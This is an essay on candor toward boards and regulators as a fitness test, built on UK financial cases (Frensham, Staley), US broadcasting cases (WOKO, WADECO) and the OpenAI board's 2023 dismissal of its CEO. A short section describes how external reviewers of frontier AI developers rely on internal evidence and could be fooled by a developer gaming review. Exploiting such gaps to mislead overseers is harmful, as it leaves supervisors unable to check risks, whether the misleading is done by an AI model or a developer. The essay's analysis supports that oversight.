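# Candor toward boards and regulators as a test of fitness for AI executives

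## What a candor test is and whom it protects

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The board said this had hindered it in exercising its responsibilities and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no examples, and Altman was back in the job within days.

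Candor here means telling an overseer the truth, including relevant facts it has not asked for. An executive can fall short of this without saying anything false, for example by dodging a question or leaving out facts that would have changed the overseer's mind. Some regulated industries have a candor test, a rule that makes candor a condition of holding office. Under such a rule, a person who misleads the authorities can lose a position or a licence, even if the authorities would have forgiven what the person was hiding.

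If a British bank's board had dismissed its chief executive in the words OpenAI's directors used, the bank would have had to report the dismissal to a regulator. Senior managers in British finance need a regulator's approval before starting work. As its rules stood in December 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms, required a firm to report such a dismissal as soon as practicable, within one business day where possible, and no exit agreement could override that duty. (The Prudential Regulation Authority, which approves bank chief executives, has its own version of the procedure.) The executive's approval ended with the job, so any other firm that wanted the same person for a senior post had to apply for a new approval. Under *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation*, a chapter of its handbook, the FCA would then consider the dismissal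 and, as a separate criterion, whether the candidate had been "candid and truthful" with regulators.

The bank's accusation would not decide that application. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2015), who reviews complaints against the FCA, explained in one case that a record of an irregular departure changes the procedure for a later application but does not affect the final assessment of fitness. The regulator still has to judge for itself what the person did. Altman faced no such process because no regulator had approved him for his post.

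### Boards, regulators and frontier developers

The board of directors of a company or charity appoints the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive if it loses confidence. Directors usually have other jobs. Of the four who remained on OpenAI's board after the announcement, only the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. Another ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and a third worked at a Georgetown University research center. Unusually, the board belonged to a nonprofit that governed everything OpenAI did, and its independent directors held no shares in the business. OpenAI said their task was to make sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits humanity.

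A regulator is a public authority whose powers come from statute. It writes rules, inspects companies and, in some industries, decides who may work there. Boards and regulators are both called supervisors here, meaning bodies charged with overseeing an executive or a company. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A candor test protects the people a supervisor acts for. The FCA acts for customers and everyone else who relies on the financial system, a medical council acts for patients, and OpenAI's board, if one takes its mission at face value, acts for nearly everyone. These people are not present when an executive briefs the supervisor, and they will probably never learn what the executive left out.

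### What a fitness test decides

A candor test is one part of a fitness test, which is a judgment, made before appointment or while in office, on whether a person may hold a position. In British finance, the firm judges first and the regulator can then disagree. The main headings in the FCA's *FIT 1 General* are honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. Firms must reassess their senior managers' fitness at least once a year. A person who fails may face disqualification, which means removal or exclusion from a position or licence. Under section 56 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, *Prohibition orders*, the FCA can bar people from regulated work if it appears to the FCA that they are not "a fit and proper person".

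Such a case uses evidence of past conduct to answer a question about the future. English judges developed this principle mostly in cases about doctors. In 2006 the Court of Appeal considered the case of Roy Meadow, a pediatrician who had faced proceedings over expert evidence he gave at a trial. The court held that a panel on fitness to practise "looks forward not back", that its purpose is to protect the public from people who are not fit to practise, and that it studies what they did in order to judge what they are like now. The GTCS's *Appendix 2*, a digest of case law from the General Teaching Council for Scotland, reproduces the passage for use with teachers.

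*Cohen v General Medical Council* (2008), a less famous case, shows what this means in practice. An anesthetist appealed to the High Court after a disciplinary panel found misconduct and went straight on to find him unfit. He had not talked to a patient about the patient's recent stroke before surgery, had kept poor records and had not examined the patient properly afterwards. The judge agreed about the misconduct but held that, before finding him unfit, the panel should have asked whether the failings were easy to remedy, whether he had remedied them and whether he was likely to repeat them. He had put them right, and a repeat was very unlikely, so the judge replaced the finding of unfitness with a warning.

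A fitness decision can rest on public confidence as well as prediction. The judge in *Cohen* said a panel must also protect public confidence in doctors, and the FCA goes further. It accepts that serious misconduct in private life may make someone unfit, even with little or no risk of a repeat at work, if their presence in the industry could undermine confidence in the regulatory system. Someone who loses a career on that basis might fairly ask how the decision differs from punishment.

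In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court of the United States considered whether barring people from an industry counts as punishment. The American bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had concluded that three Oklahoma bankers arranged loans that were nominally for third parties but really for one of the three, John Hudson. They settled. Each paid between $12,500 and $16,500 and agreed to stay out of banking unless the regulators let him back in. Prosecutors later charged them over the same loans, and the bankers objected that the Constitution forbids punishing anyone twice for one offense. The Court ruled against them. It held that exclusion from an industry has not historically counted as punishment, because the government is taking back a privilege it chose to grant, and that exclusion is far from imprisonment. The justices conceded that a ban deters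 others, as a punishment would, but thought this was not enough to make it criminal.

The ruling covers the fines as well as the bans, so it separates disqualification only from criminal punishment. The FCA's *ENFG 5 Prohibition orders and withdrawal of approval* is more useful for distinguishing a ban from a fine. The FCA treats fines, public censure, restitution and prosecution as separate tools, which it can use alongside a ban. Before it withdraws someone's approval, it considers whether a fine or a censure would be enough. The breadth of a ban depends partly on the risk the person poses, and the FCA can lift the ban later if that risk has gone. These rules make much more sense as a way to keep a person away from a particular kind of power for as long as they are dangerous there than as a way to give people what they deserve.

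Compensation is easier to distinguish from a test of fitness. The regulator in the *Hudson* case alleged that the loans had cost two small banks almost $900,000. Barring the three men from banking did not recover any of that money and was not meant to.

Dismissal and disqualification both remove an executive from a job, but disqualification also limits which jobs that person can take next. A board can dismiss a chief executive over strategy, poor results or a bad relationship with the directors, and the executive is free to work elsewhere. The FCA can bar someone from a single function, from one type of firm or from all regulated financial work. That wider effect is a reason to require stronger evidence for disqualification than a board needs when it simply wants a new chief executive.

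### Why supervisors depend on what executives tell them

Suppose a frontier developer has just trained a model. Its staff test whether the model can carry out a long piece of AI research unaided, and it does far better than anyone expected. The result is held on the company's own servers, no customer has seen the model, and no outside scientist can repeat the test. The directors do not ask about the result because they do not know that anyone ran the test. If the chief executive tells the directors that work on the new model is going well, this may be true, but they will make their decisions without knowing about the result.

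A duty only to avoid lying would not help supervisors much, because they can only ask about what they already suspect. A regulator with legal powers can demand documents, but it has to know which ones. Banks are a little easier to supervise in this respect, since a loan leaves traces with borrowers, auditors and other lenders. In the *Hudson* case it took an examination of two banks to persuade the regulator that the loans were not what they seemed. But a test that an AI company runs on its own model may leave no trace outside the company.

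A similar dependence is visible in the work of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. It reviewed a risk report, published in February 2026, in which Anthropic assessed the danger that AI would automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models, none of which the public could see. Anthropic shared some of that evidence with METR through other joint work.

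A later review had less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. The company had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. The reviewers do not accuse Anthropic of hiding anything from them, but they would have had no independent way to notice if something had been missing from the report. METR had acknowledged this weakness a year earlier, around the time of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it said that its practices would not hold up against a developer that set out to game the review.

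METR works by agreement and cannot compel anyone to answer, so a regulator with powers of inspection would be in a stronger position. It is hard to judge how much stronger, because an inspector still starts from what the company chose to measure and write down.

### Candor, publicity, competence and judgment

A company can be open with a supervisor without being open with the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to non-public information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic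 had redacted material and whether the redactions mattered to the findings.

What a company tells the public and what it tells an overseer can differ by only a few words. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. Brinsa criticizes that gap, and a reader of the public version may well agree. But the evaluators received the version that expressed more uncertainty, which is what matters for candor toward an overseer. The complaint would have been different and more serious if they had received only the public wording.

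Candor is also separate from competence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it thought the staff survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A supervisor who read that might reasonably think less of the company's analysis, but would have no reason to think the company had deceived it, because a supervisor can reject a bad argument when the company shows its reasoning. Whether a bad argument is deceptive depends on what the speaker knows. An executive who presents a poor survey as solid is deceiving the supervisor if they know it is worthless, but is only mistaken if they believe in it. Recklessness falls between the two, and means making a statement while aware of a risk that it misleads, when taking that risk is unreasonable.

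Private honesty is harder to separate from candor, and regulators do not separate the two entirely. A person might lie to a spouse for years and still hand every awkward document to the regulator. The FCA nevertheless regards dishonesty outside work as always relevant to fitness, though it says firms should not assume that people will repeat at work what they do at home, and need not monitor employees' private lives without good reason. On this view, private dishonesty is evidence, sometimes weak, of how someone will treat a regulator, while deceiving the regulator is itself the failure of candor.

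Candor also differs from judgment about safety, though the two are easy to confuse when the subject is AI. An executive can give the board every test result and then argue for releasing a model that the directors think is dangerous. If the directors decide the executive is wrong, they have the information they need to overrule or dismiss the person. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records a disagreement of this sort. After reading the private version of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could reach that view because Anthropic had shared the evidence. An executive can also be cautious about every release and still tell the board as little as possible.

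OpenAI's directors fired Altman over a lack of candor, as far as their reasons came out at the time. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* quoted an internal memo that attributed the decision to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, not to "malfeasance" or anything to do with the company's safety practices. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Axios that no single incident had led to the decision. The directors had come to doubt that Altman was being fully candid, and felt they could not oversee the safe development of the technology if they could not trust what he told them.

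## The duty to volunteer information in British finance

The FCA imposes written duties on executives in British finance to show the kind of candor that OpenAI's directors expected. Executives owe these duties to the regulator rather than the board, and some apply even when the regulator has not asked for information.

### What firms and managers must disclose

The broadest duty falls on the firm. Principle 11 of the FCA's Principles for Businesses requires a firm to deal with its regulators in an open and cooperative way, and to disclose to a regulator anything about itself "of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". The Upper Tribunal, which rehears contested FCA decisions, set out this wording in *Frensham v FCA* (2021). A supporting rule requires a firm to tell the FCA as soon as practicable if it learns something that would reasonably be material to an approved person's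 fitness.

Individual Conduct Rule 3 requires the firm's staff themselves to be "open and cooperative" with the FCA, the PRA and other regulators. The FCA's guidance gives the example of a person who breaches the rule by leaving out, without good reason, something they know when answering a regulator's questions. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 goes further by requiring senior managers to disclose appropriately any information that the FCA or the PRA would reasonably expect to receive. The Upper Tribunal explained in *Staley v FCA* (2025) that this includes information nobody has requested.

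Principle 11 and the two conduct rules are binding, but the "candid and truthful" criterion in FIT 2.1 is guidance. The FCA marks each provision in its handbook R for a rule or G for guidance, and this one has a G. In *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026), the text in force that February, the FCA stated that FIT contains no rules, so strictly speaking nobody can breach FIT 2.1. The FCA considers the criterion when it applies a binding statutory test, under which it may approve a candidate only if it is satisfied that the person is fit and proper.

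The FCA revised FIT on September 1, 2026, but did not change the wording of the candor criterion. FIT's list of relevant matters used to cover dismissals and requested resignations in a single item. Resignations now have their own item, and their relevance depends on the circumstances, such as whether they cast doubt on the person's honesty. The FCA also added court or tribunal findings of harassment, victimization and discrimination, and similar findings by an employer, including findings of bullying. The bigger changes are in *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, where the FCA now explains at length how to weigh a breach of the conduct rules and how to treat misconduct in private life.

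Under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, silence can be a breach on its own. Suppose a bank's chief executive truthfully tells the FCA that a new payments system is on schedule, but does not mention that it lost customers' transactions in a test the week before. The chief executive would have to disclose the failure if the FCA would reasonably expect to hear about it, even though the FCA never asked about tests.

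The standard is objective, so a sincere belief that the test was unimportant is not enough. The FCA considers whether the manager could reasonably have assumed that the information would matter to the regulator, and whether it concerned the manager personally or the firm. It also considers whether a manager who decided against reporting did so after reasonable enquiry and analysis. This gives some protection to a manager who looks into a problem properly and reasonably concludes that the FCA would not need to know, but not to one who never considered the matter.

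People applying for approval face an even stricter expectation. In a 2006 case, a predecessor of the Upper Tribunal upheld the regulator's refusal to authorize Eversure Financial Services and to approve Frederick Young to work there. Their forms did not disclose that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had written that it was inclined to refuse an application for membership. The tribunal reasoned that the regulator depended entirely on applicants for full and accurate information, and would fail in its public function if it did not insist on "absolute disclosure". It added that the regulator has to rely on small firms to come forward because they have little regular contact with supervisors.

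### Dishonesty, lack of integrity and recklessness

An executive who misleads the FCA may have planned to deceive it or been careless with a draft. The law has separate terms for different degrees of fault, and the consequences depend heavily on which applies.

In *Frensham*, the Upper Tribunal described honesty as a basic moral quality that society expects of everyone. It means being truthful about important matters and respecting other people's property. Integrity is broader and more demanding, and means keeping to the ethical standards of one's profession. The tribunal borrowed an example from *Wingate v SRA* (2018), a Court of Appeal case about solicitors. A solicitor negotiating for a client will take more care not to mislead than most people would in ordinary conversation. Someone can therefore lack integrity without lying, although a dishonest person always lacks integrity. The tribunal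 regards dishonesty as more serious than a lack of integrity.

Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of misleading someone, is one way of lacking integrity without being dishonest. The tribunal judges whether the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances as the person understood them. Someone who never saw the risk is not reckless, even if a more experienced colleague would have spotted it.

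The tribunal can reject a denial, though, and infer that the person saw the risk if it would have been obvious to a reasonable professional in the same position. The person also need not have realized that taking the risk was morally wrong. In the tribunal's view, someone who sees an unreasonable risk of this kind and feels no moral difficulty about it has a defective ethical compass. Deliberately ignoring the obvious also counts as a lack of integrity.

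Carelessness is less serious than any of these, but it can break the openness rules too. The Upper Tribunal said in *Staley* that a manager who did not see the risk of misleading the FCA might still breach Individual Conduct Rule 3 or Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, for example by failing to take reasonable care before approving a statement. A breach of those rules therefore does not prove bad character. When the FCA sought to ban Jon Frensham and Jes Staley, it also alleged a lack of integrity.

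### What Jon Frensham did not report

Frensham was a financial adviser who ran a small firm and was the only person in it with FCA approval. In March 2016 police arrested him after a complaint from a teenager's father, then released him on bail with conditions that restricted unsupervised contact with anyone under 18. That arrest never led to a charge. In September, while still on bail, he traveled to meet someone who had told him online that she was 15. She was an adult who had tricked him into the meeting. Police arrested him again and he went to prison to await trial. In March 2017 a jury convicted him of attempting to meet a child after sexual grooming, and the judge gave him a 22-month suspended sentence.

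His wife told the FCA about the conviction three days later. But the Upper Tribunal identified four earlier or later matters that he should have reported and did not:

- his first arrest and the bail conditions
- his second arrest and his time in custody
- the Chartered Insurance Institute's investigation of him, and its refusal to renew the annual statement of professional standing that he needed to give retail investment advice
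- the institute's decision in April 2020 to expel him

He had an explanation for each. He thought the first arrest was a personal matter and did not believe he had committed a crime. In prison, he said, he could not use a telephone for five weeks and did not know the FCA's postal address. He admitted he should have reported the lapse of his professional statement, but said he had been waiting for the FCA to decide whether he could continue. He was appealing his expulsion, so he thought the institute had not yet made a decision he could report.

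The tribunal was unimpressed, because Frensham knew the FCA was in Canary Wharf and a letter with an incomplete address would most likely have arrived. His lawyers could also have passed on a message. The tribunal concluded that he had wanted to get the business back in order before making contact, because the firm had nobody to run it for a while and he feared the FCA would close it. More fundamentally, he had kept deciding for himself what was relevant to his fitness, when that was the FCA's decision.

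Although he stayed silent, a member of the public told the FCA about the second arrest almost immediately, and the institute appears to have told it about the lapsed statement. The FCA then left his business unrestricted for years. The tribunal held that none of this excused him. It took a strict view of candor, under which a person can fail in the duty even when the regulator already has the facts.

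The FCA's formal decision to ban him, in October 2020, rested mainly on the conviction and did not rely on these failures to report. The tribunal said it would probably have asked the FCA to reconsider if the conviction had been the only ground. It called the FCA's attempt to link the nature of the offense to his professional role "speculative and unconvincing". The FCA had no regulatory concerns about how he did his work, before or after the conviction, and most of his clients had stayed with him.

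Law firms differ slightly on why the tribunal upheld the ban. Cohen & Gresser, in *Non-financial misconduct reassessed in light of Frensham v The Financial Conduct Authority*, attributed the result to Frensham's failure to be open. Latham & Watkins cited both that failure and his breach of bail. The second account is closer to the judgment, but candor seems to have mattered most. The tribunal treated the breach of bail partly as evidence about candor, because a man who ignored the law to suit himself might also put his own interests ahead of his duty to the regulator. It found no evidence that he was likely to reoffend but had "serious concerns" that he would go on putting his interests above that duty. It also remarked that, in its experience, an offense is often less damaging than how the person deals with the consequences.

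The FCA had known all the relevant facts during its own proceedings, but it made Frensham's silence part of its formal case only when the dispute reached the tribunal. The tribunal agreed that Frensham had a point about fairness, but gave this little weight because it was hearing the whole matter afresh. It also criticized the FCA's evidence. An FCA manager had attributed the long delay in acting against Frensham to a thorough assessment of his conduct, but questioning revealed that senior staff had spent much of that time discussing how to handle such cases. The tribunal said the FCA had not shown the candor it would expect from the people it regulates.

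*Frensham* is still good evidence that staying silent can end a career, but a similar conviction alone might be enough for a ban today. The FCA now says that a prison sentence, even a suspended one, is likely to make private misconduct serious enough to count against a person's fitness, subject to matters such as age and rehabilitation. It also says that it does not have to show direct damage to public confidence.

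### Jes Staley and the letter of October 2019

Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. He had spent most of his career at JPMorgan, where he got to know the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a client of the private bank that Staley then ran. American authorities arrested Epstein on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, and newspapers began to write about his links with prominent men. On August 15 an FCA director, Jonathan Davidson, called Barclays' chairman, Nigel Higgins. The FCA wanted to know whether the board had informed itself about any association Epstein had with Staley or the bank, and was comfortable with it.

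At first Staley was going to write an account for Barclays to pass on, but after discussions that included his personal lawyer, the bank decided to reply itself. Robert Hoyt, its general counsel, helped prepare the letter, and Higgins read a draft to Davidson over the telephone. According to the FCA's case, Staley reviewed a nearly final version, was expressly asked whether it was fair and accurate, and said he was comfortable with the language. Higgins sent it on October 8.

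The case depended on two statements Barclays made to the FCA. It said Staley had confirmed that he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein, and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". The Upper Tribunal had a great deal of evidence about the first statement. The two men exchanged more than 1,200 emails between 2008 and 2012, and Staley accepted that he had visited Epstein's New York house about 40 times between July 2009 and the end of 2012. In a 2011 email he told Epstein that he and his wife counted him as "one of our deepest friends". On the second statement, the FCA reported in *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) that the two were in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment on October 28, 2015. They also had indirect contact in 2016 and 2017.

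Staley denied that the letter was misleading. He argued that it was written only to assure the FCA that neither he nor Barclays had known about or taken part in Epstein's crimes, not to define his friendship with Epstein. He said it was unfair to judge his state of mind by comparing a short letter with years of private emails, and that he had understood "contact" to mean meeting in person. His lawyers also asked the tribunal to consider whether a man with his record was likely to have risked misleading the FCA.

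Parts of this defense had some merit. The FCA did not allege that Staley had taken part in Epstein's crimes or known about them. It had also failed to keep adequate records of its calls with Higgins, which made it harder to establish what the regulator had asked. Where Higgins's and Davidson's accounts of the calls differed, the tribunal preferred Higgins's. Davidson could say little about whether he had asked for the wording about a close relationship after hearing the draft.

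But the tribunal treated some of Staley's evidence with caution. He had said in his written statement that his relationship with Epstein was never close, then admitted under cross-examination that he "misspoke". He had also told the FCA in an interview that he had no idea of the conduct alleged against Epstein. The tribunal found this untrue, since he had learned of numerous civil complaints by 2011. It did not think he had deliberately tried to mislead the tribunal itself.

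On June 26, 2025, the tribunal ruled against Staley. It found that both statements were inaccurate, that he knew this, and that he acted recklessly in approving the letter, according to *Staley v FCA* (2025), a summary by the barristers' chambers 4 Stone Buildings. His lawyers had conceded that if he saw a risk of misleading the FCA, it was unreasonable to take it, so recklessness depended on whether he was aware of the risk. The FCA reported that the tribunal also found that Staley had a clear motive for playing down the relationship, and that when he described it to Barclays he had no reason to think the emails would ever come out.

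The FCA alleged that Staley acted recklessly and without integrity in approving the letter. The tribunal therefore had to decide whether he knew the letter was wrong and saw that it might mislead, but not whether he set out to deceive. This is why his conduct was described as reckless rather than as lying, even though he knew the letter was wrong. The finding against him was enough to end his career at the top of British banking.

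The ban covers only senior management and other positions of significant influence. The tribunal could overturn it only by sending the decision back to the FCA, but it could set the fine itself. It cut the fine from the FCA's £1,812,800 to £1.1 million because Barclays, after the FCA's decision, had refused to let Staley receive deferred shares. The Irish Times, in *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025), put the reduction at 40 percent. The deadline for seeking permission to appeal passed on July 10, 2025, and the FCA issued its final notice on July 23.

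The FCA and the PRA had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. They found that he had breached his duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, but he remained chief executive for another three years. The contrast with the later case suggests that the FCA takes a failure of integrity toward itself much more seriously.

Staley might have lost his job even if he had told the truth in 2019. Andrew Bailey, who led the FCA at the time, testified that it relied on the letter when it decided to take no further action. If the letter had been accurate, the FCA might have investigated the friendship and found other reasons to doubt his judgment.

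### Whether misleading the FCA disqualifies automatically

Misleading the FCA does not automatically disqualify anyone. The FCA says in its current guidance that a breach of its requirements does not by itself make a person unfit, and that not every breach of the integrity rule does. Assessors should look at each case separately and consider whether the breach involved dishonesty, whether the person knew they were breaking the rules, what harm resulted and how long ago it happened. Remorse and evidence of rehabilitation help. A pattern of breaches counts against the person, and seniority, such as a chief executive's, may too.

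Andrew Tinney, a former chief operating officer of Barclays' wealth business, escaped a ban even though he had acted recklessly. In 2012 he received a document criticizing the culture in the business's American branch. When an anonymous email to the bank's chairman alleged that someone had suppressed a report on culture, Tinney helped draft the response. According to Financial Reporter's *Upper Tribunal reverses FCA ban of former Barclays Wealth COO*, the tribunal found that he had recklessly given the impression that the document did not exist, which breached his duty to act with integrity, but it did not think he deserved a ban. The allegation had gone to the bank's chairman, so the case is only indirect evidence of how the tribunal treats someone who misleads the FCA.

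An executive who knowingly misleads the FCA has little reason to expect leniency. When the tribunal decided *Frensham*, the FCA's published examples of conduct that had led to bans included failing to disclose material matters such as criminal convictions. Many of the factors the FCA now lists would also have counted against Staley. He held one of the most senior jobs in British banking, he knew the letter was inaccurate, and the tribunal found he had shown no remorse.

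Remorse is hard to apply as a factor when someone contests the case. Frensham told the Upper Tribunal that he accepted the jury's verdict but had not intended to have sex with a 15-year-old. The tribunal thought he believed this, though it did not think it was true. It noted that he could easily have helped his case by accepting the verdict without reservation, and took his refusal as a sign that he was giving honest evidence. It then relied on the same answer to find that he had not shown genuine remorse for the offense.

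## The ban on deceiving the licensing agency in American broadcasting

American broadcasters owe a similar duty of candor to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, but the sanction falls on the license holder, usually a company. If a manager deceives the agency, the company can lose the right to broadcast, which hurts shareholders who may have known nothing about the deception.

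### What the FCC forbids

FCC law distinguishes misrepresentation, which is a false statement of fact, from lack of candor, which covers concealment and evasion. Both offenses require intent to deceive, so the FCC will not disqualify an applicant for a careless omission. The federal appeals court in Washington set out both definitions in *Swan Creek Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Rogers, 1994), an appeal by two would-be station owners in Ohio. The opinion explained that an applicant must be "fully forthcoming" about every fact relevant to a matter before the agency, even if the agency has not asked about it.

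Few people admit that they meant to deceive a regulator, so the FCC usually has to infer intent. The same court held that proof that a statement was false and that the speaker knew it is enough to do so. Garland (2000) applied this rule in *Contemporary Media, Inc., et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* to three companies that ran five radio stations in Missouri and Indiana. Prosecutors had charged their sole owner, Michael Rice, with sexually abusing children. In June 1991, while he was in the hospital, two of the companies told the FCC that he had "absolutely no managerial, policy, or consultative role" in their affairs. He left the hospital that October and resumed work on station projects. Yet a report to the FCC the following May said that his status had not changed and that he had no managerial or policy role.

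The companies argued that they had been candid because the second report left out the word "consultative", which they said should have alerted the FCC that Rice was now giving advice. Garland replied that only a skeptical reader comparing the two reports line by line would have noticed. There was also evidence that Rice had helped run the stations, including by pressing for a general manager to be dismissed. The companies lost all their licenses. The FCC also relied on Rice's later convictions, but the companies conceded in court that intentional misrepresentation would have been enough to justify the decision.

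Since 2003 a written rule, 47 CFR 1.17, has also covered some statements made without intent to deceive. One clause, which applies to both written and spoken statements, forbids people from intentionally giving the FCC incorrect material information or intentionally leaving out material information needed to keep a statement from being misleading. Another clause covers only written statements and does not mention intent. A materially incorrect or misleading statement breaks that clause if the person who made it had no "reasonable basis for believing" that it was correct and not misleading.

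The FCC explained in the Federal Register (2003) that people who write to it in a licensing dispute or an investigation know it will rely on the facts they give, so they must take reasonable steps to check them. The rule covers applicants, license holders and anyone under investigation, but not lawyers or engineers who file on a client's behalf. It also doesn't apply to most debates over new regulations, because the agency did not want policy arguments to become disputes over who was telling the truth. The opening of the rule, as reproduced in the FCC's *Truthful and accurate statements to the Commission*, had not changed by August 2026.

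The reasonable-basis clause gave the FCC more ways to penalize carelessness, but it kept the agency's old definitions of misrepresentation and lack of candor. British financial regulation is stricter, since recklessness was enough to ban Jes Staley. The FCC would have needed to find that he intended to deceive, although it could probably have inferred this from his knowledge that Barclays' letter was inaccurate.

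### The hidden shareholder in Albany

In the leading case on deceiving the FCC, a radio station hid a shareholder's stake, though the secret is not known to have affected any of the agency's decisions. Around 1930 Harold Smith, co-owner of WOKO, an unprofitable station in Poughkeepsie, New York, asked CBS to take it on as an affiliate. Sam Pickard, a CBS vice president, told him the network would be interested if the station moved to Albany. Smith moved it, Pickard helped arrange the affiliation, and in 1931 Pickard received 24 percent of WOKO's stock. He asked Smith to keep this quiet because it would embarrass him in front of his colleagues. Pickard had once served on the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, and he assured Smith that the commission only cared whether any shareholders were foreign.

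*WOKO, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Miller, 1946) reports that when the newly created FCC began to ask more searching questions in 1934, Smith threatened to reveal the arrangement unless Pickard gave up the shares. Pickard put them in the name of his wife's brother-in-law, a government lawyer in Kansas City, who later testified that he had known nothing about it. Pickard's wife signed the man's name on the dividend checks, and her sister intercepted some of his mail from the company. The scheme failed after WOKO applied to renew its license in 1942. The FCC sent one of its lawyers to Albany and Kansas City, held hearings the following year, and then refused the renewal.

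The appeals court thought this was arbitrary. The FCC had not found that the truth would have changed any of its earlier decisions, and nothing in the evidence disqualified Pickard from owning the stock. Shareholders who owned just over half the company had taken no part in the deception and stood to lose most of their investment. In Miller's view, the agency could refuse a renewal over a misstatement only if the misstatement outweighed everything in the station's favor, including its satisfactory service to listeners.

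The Supreme Court disagreed in *Federal Communications Commission v. WOKO, Inc* (1946). Justice Robert Jackson wrote, "The fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed." A pointless lie can reveal a willingness to deceive the regulator just as well as a useful one. Jackson also compared WOKO with an applicant that openly refuses to name its shareholders because it thinks the question is immaterial. The FCC could lawfully have turned that applicant down, so it could hardly be unlawful to turn down one that had supplied false names. The innocent shareholders had entrusted their interests to the company's officers and had to bear the consequences.

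The ruling allowed the FCC to refuse the license but did not oblige it to. Jackson said the agency might reasonably have decided that the station's record of service outweighed the deception. He called the case a hard one, but Congress had left the decision to the FCC, and the judges would not substitute their own.

*WOKO* conflicts less than it seems to with the modern rule, which applies only to material facts. When the FCC adopted the rule, it said it wanted to exclude statements that were insignificant or extraneous to the issues before it. A list of shareholders that every applicant has to provide is neither, even if a particular name on the list would not have changed the outcome. Ralph Brown, a Yale law professor, had already read *WOKO* in much this way. In *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees*, he argued that the FCC makes information material by asking for it, and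 that asking instead what the agency would have done with the truth would "lead to endless speculation".

### The loan from the Bahamas

In 1971, WADECO, a company owned by a racially diverse group of Dallas residents, applied to take over a television channel that Belo Broadcasting had held since 1950. It had to show that it could pay to build the station and run it for three months. The best it could find was a letter from Castle Trust, a bank in the Bahamas, offering to arrange a loan of up to $2.5 million. FCC staff wanted to know who the "participating institutions" mentioned in the letter were.

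*WADECO, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Lumbard, 1980) describes what WADECO told the FCC about a proposed loan from Castle Trust. The bank's lawyer told WADECO's lawyer that the bank would not make such a large loan entirely on its own account. It might bring in other banks or trust funds it managed, and it would not identify them. WADECO's lawyer suggested deleting the phrase from the bank's letter, the bank agreed, and he filed the revised letter with the FCC. Later, two wealthy shareholders who were supposed to guarantee the loan left the company. WADECO reported that they had left, but not that they were no longer guarantors. Its president, James Wade, privately told the lawyer that the bank's letter was "null and void", but the lawyer kept assuring the FCC that the commitment was good.

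The truth came out because Belo wanted to question WADECO's principals under oath. WADECO then tried to withdraw the letter, but the FCC's hearing judge refused, and the questioning revealed the correspondence. The FCC disqualified WADECO, and Belo kept the channel. The court upheld the decision two to one. It accepted that good-faith reliance on a lawyer can make disqualification too harsh, but Wade had known about each misstatement when it was made or soon afterward and had not corrected it.

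Judge Abner Mikva dissented from Lumbard's opinion. He saw ordinary bargaining between a borrower and a lender, since nobody yet knew whether other institutions would join the loan, and he thought anyone in business would expect departing shareholders to stop guaranteeing the company's debts. Wade had never dealt with the FCC, had asked his lawyer several times to withdraw the letter, and had then deferred to the lawyer's judgment. Mikva called this confusion rather than fraud. He would have let the FCC count the lapses against WADECO when comparing it with Belo, and he feared that outright disqualification would discourage others from challenging established broadcasters.

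Mikva's dissent is persuasive on the guarantors. Even the majority said it would have hesitated to approve disqualification if WADECO's only fault had been failing to update the file. The edited letter is harder to defend. The staff had asked a direct question, and WADECO received an answer it did not want to pass on, so it changed the letter to make it seem that the question no longer arose.

### What RKO did not mention

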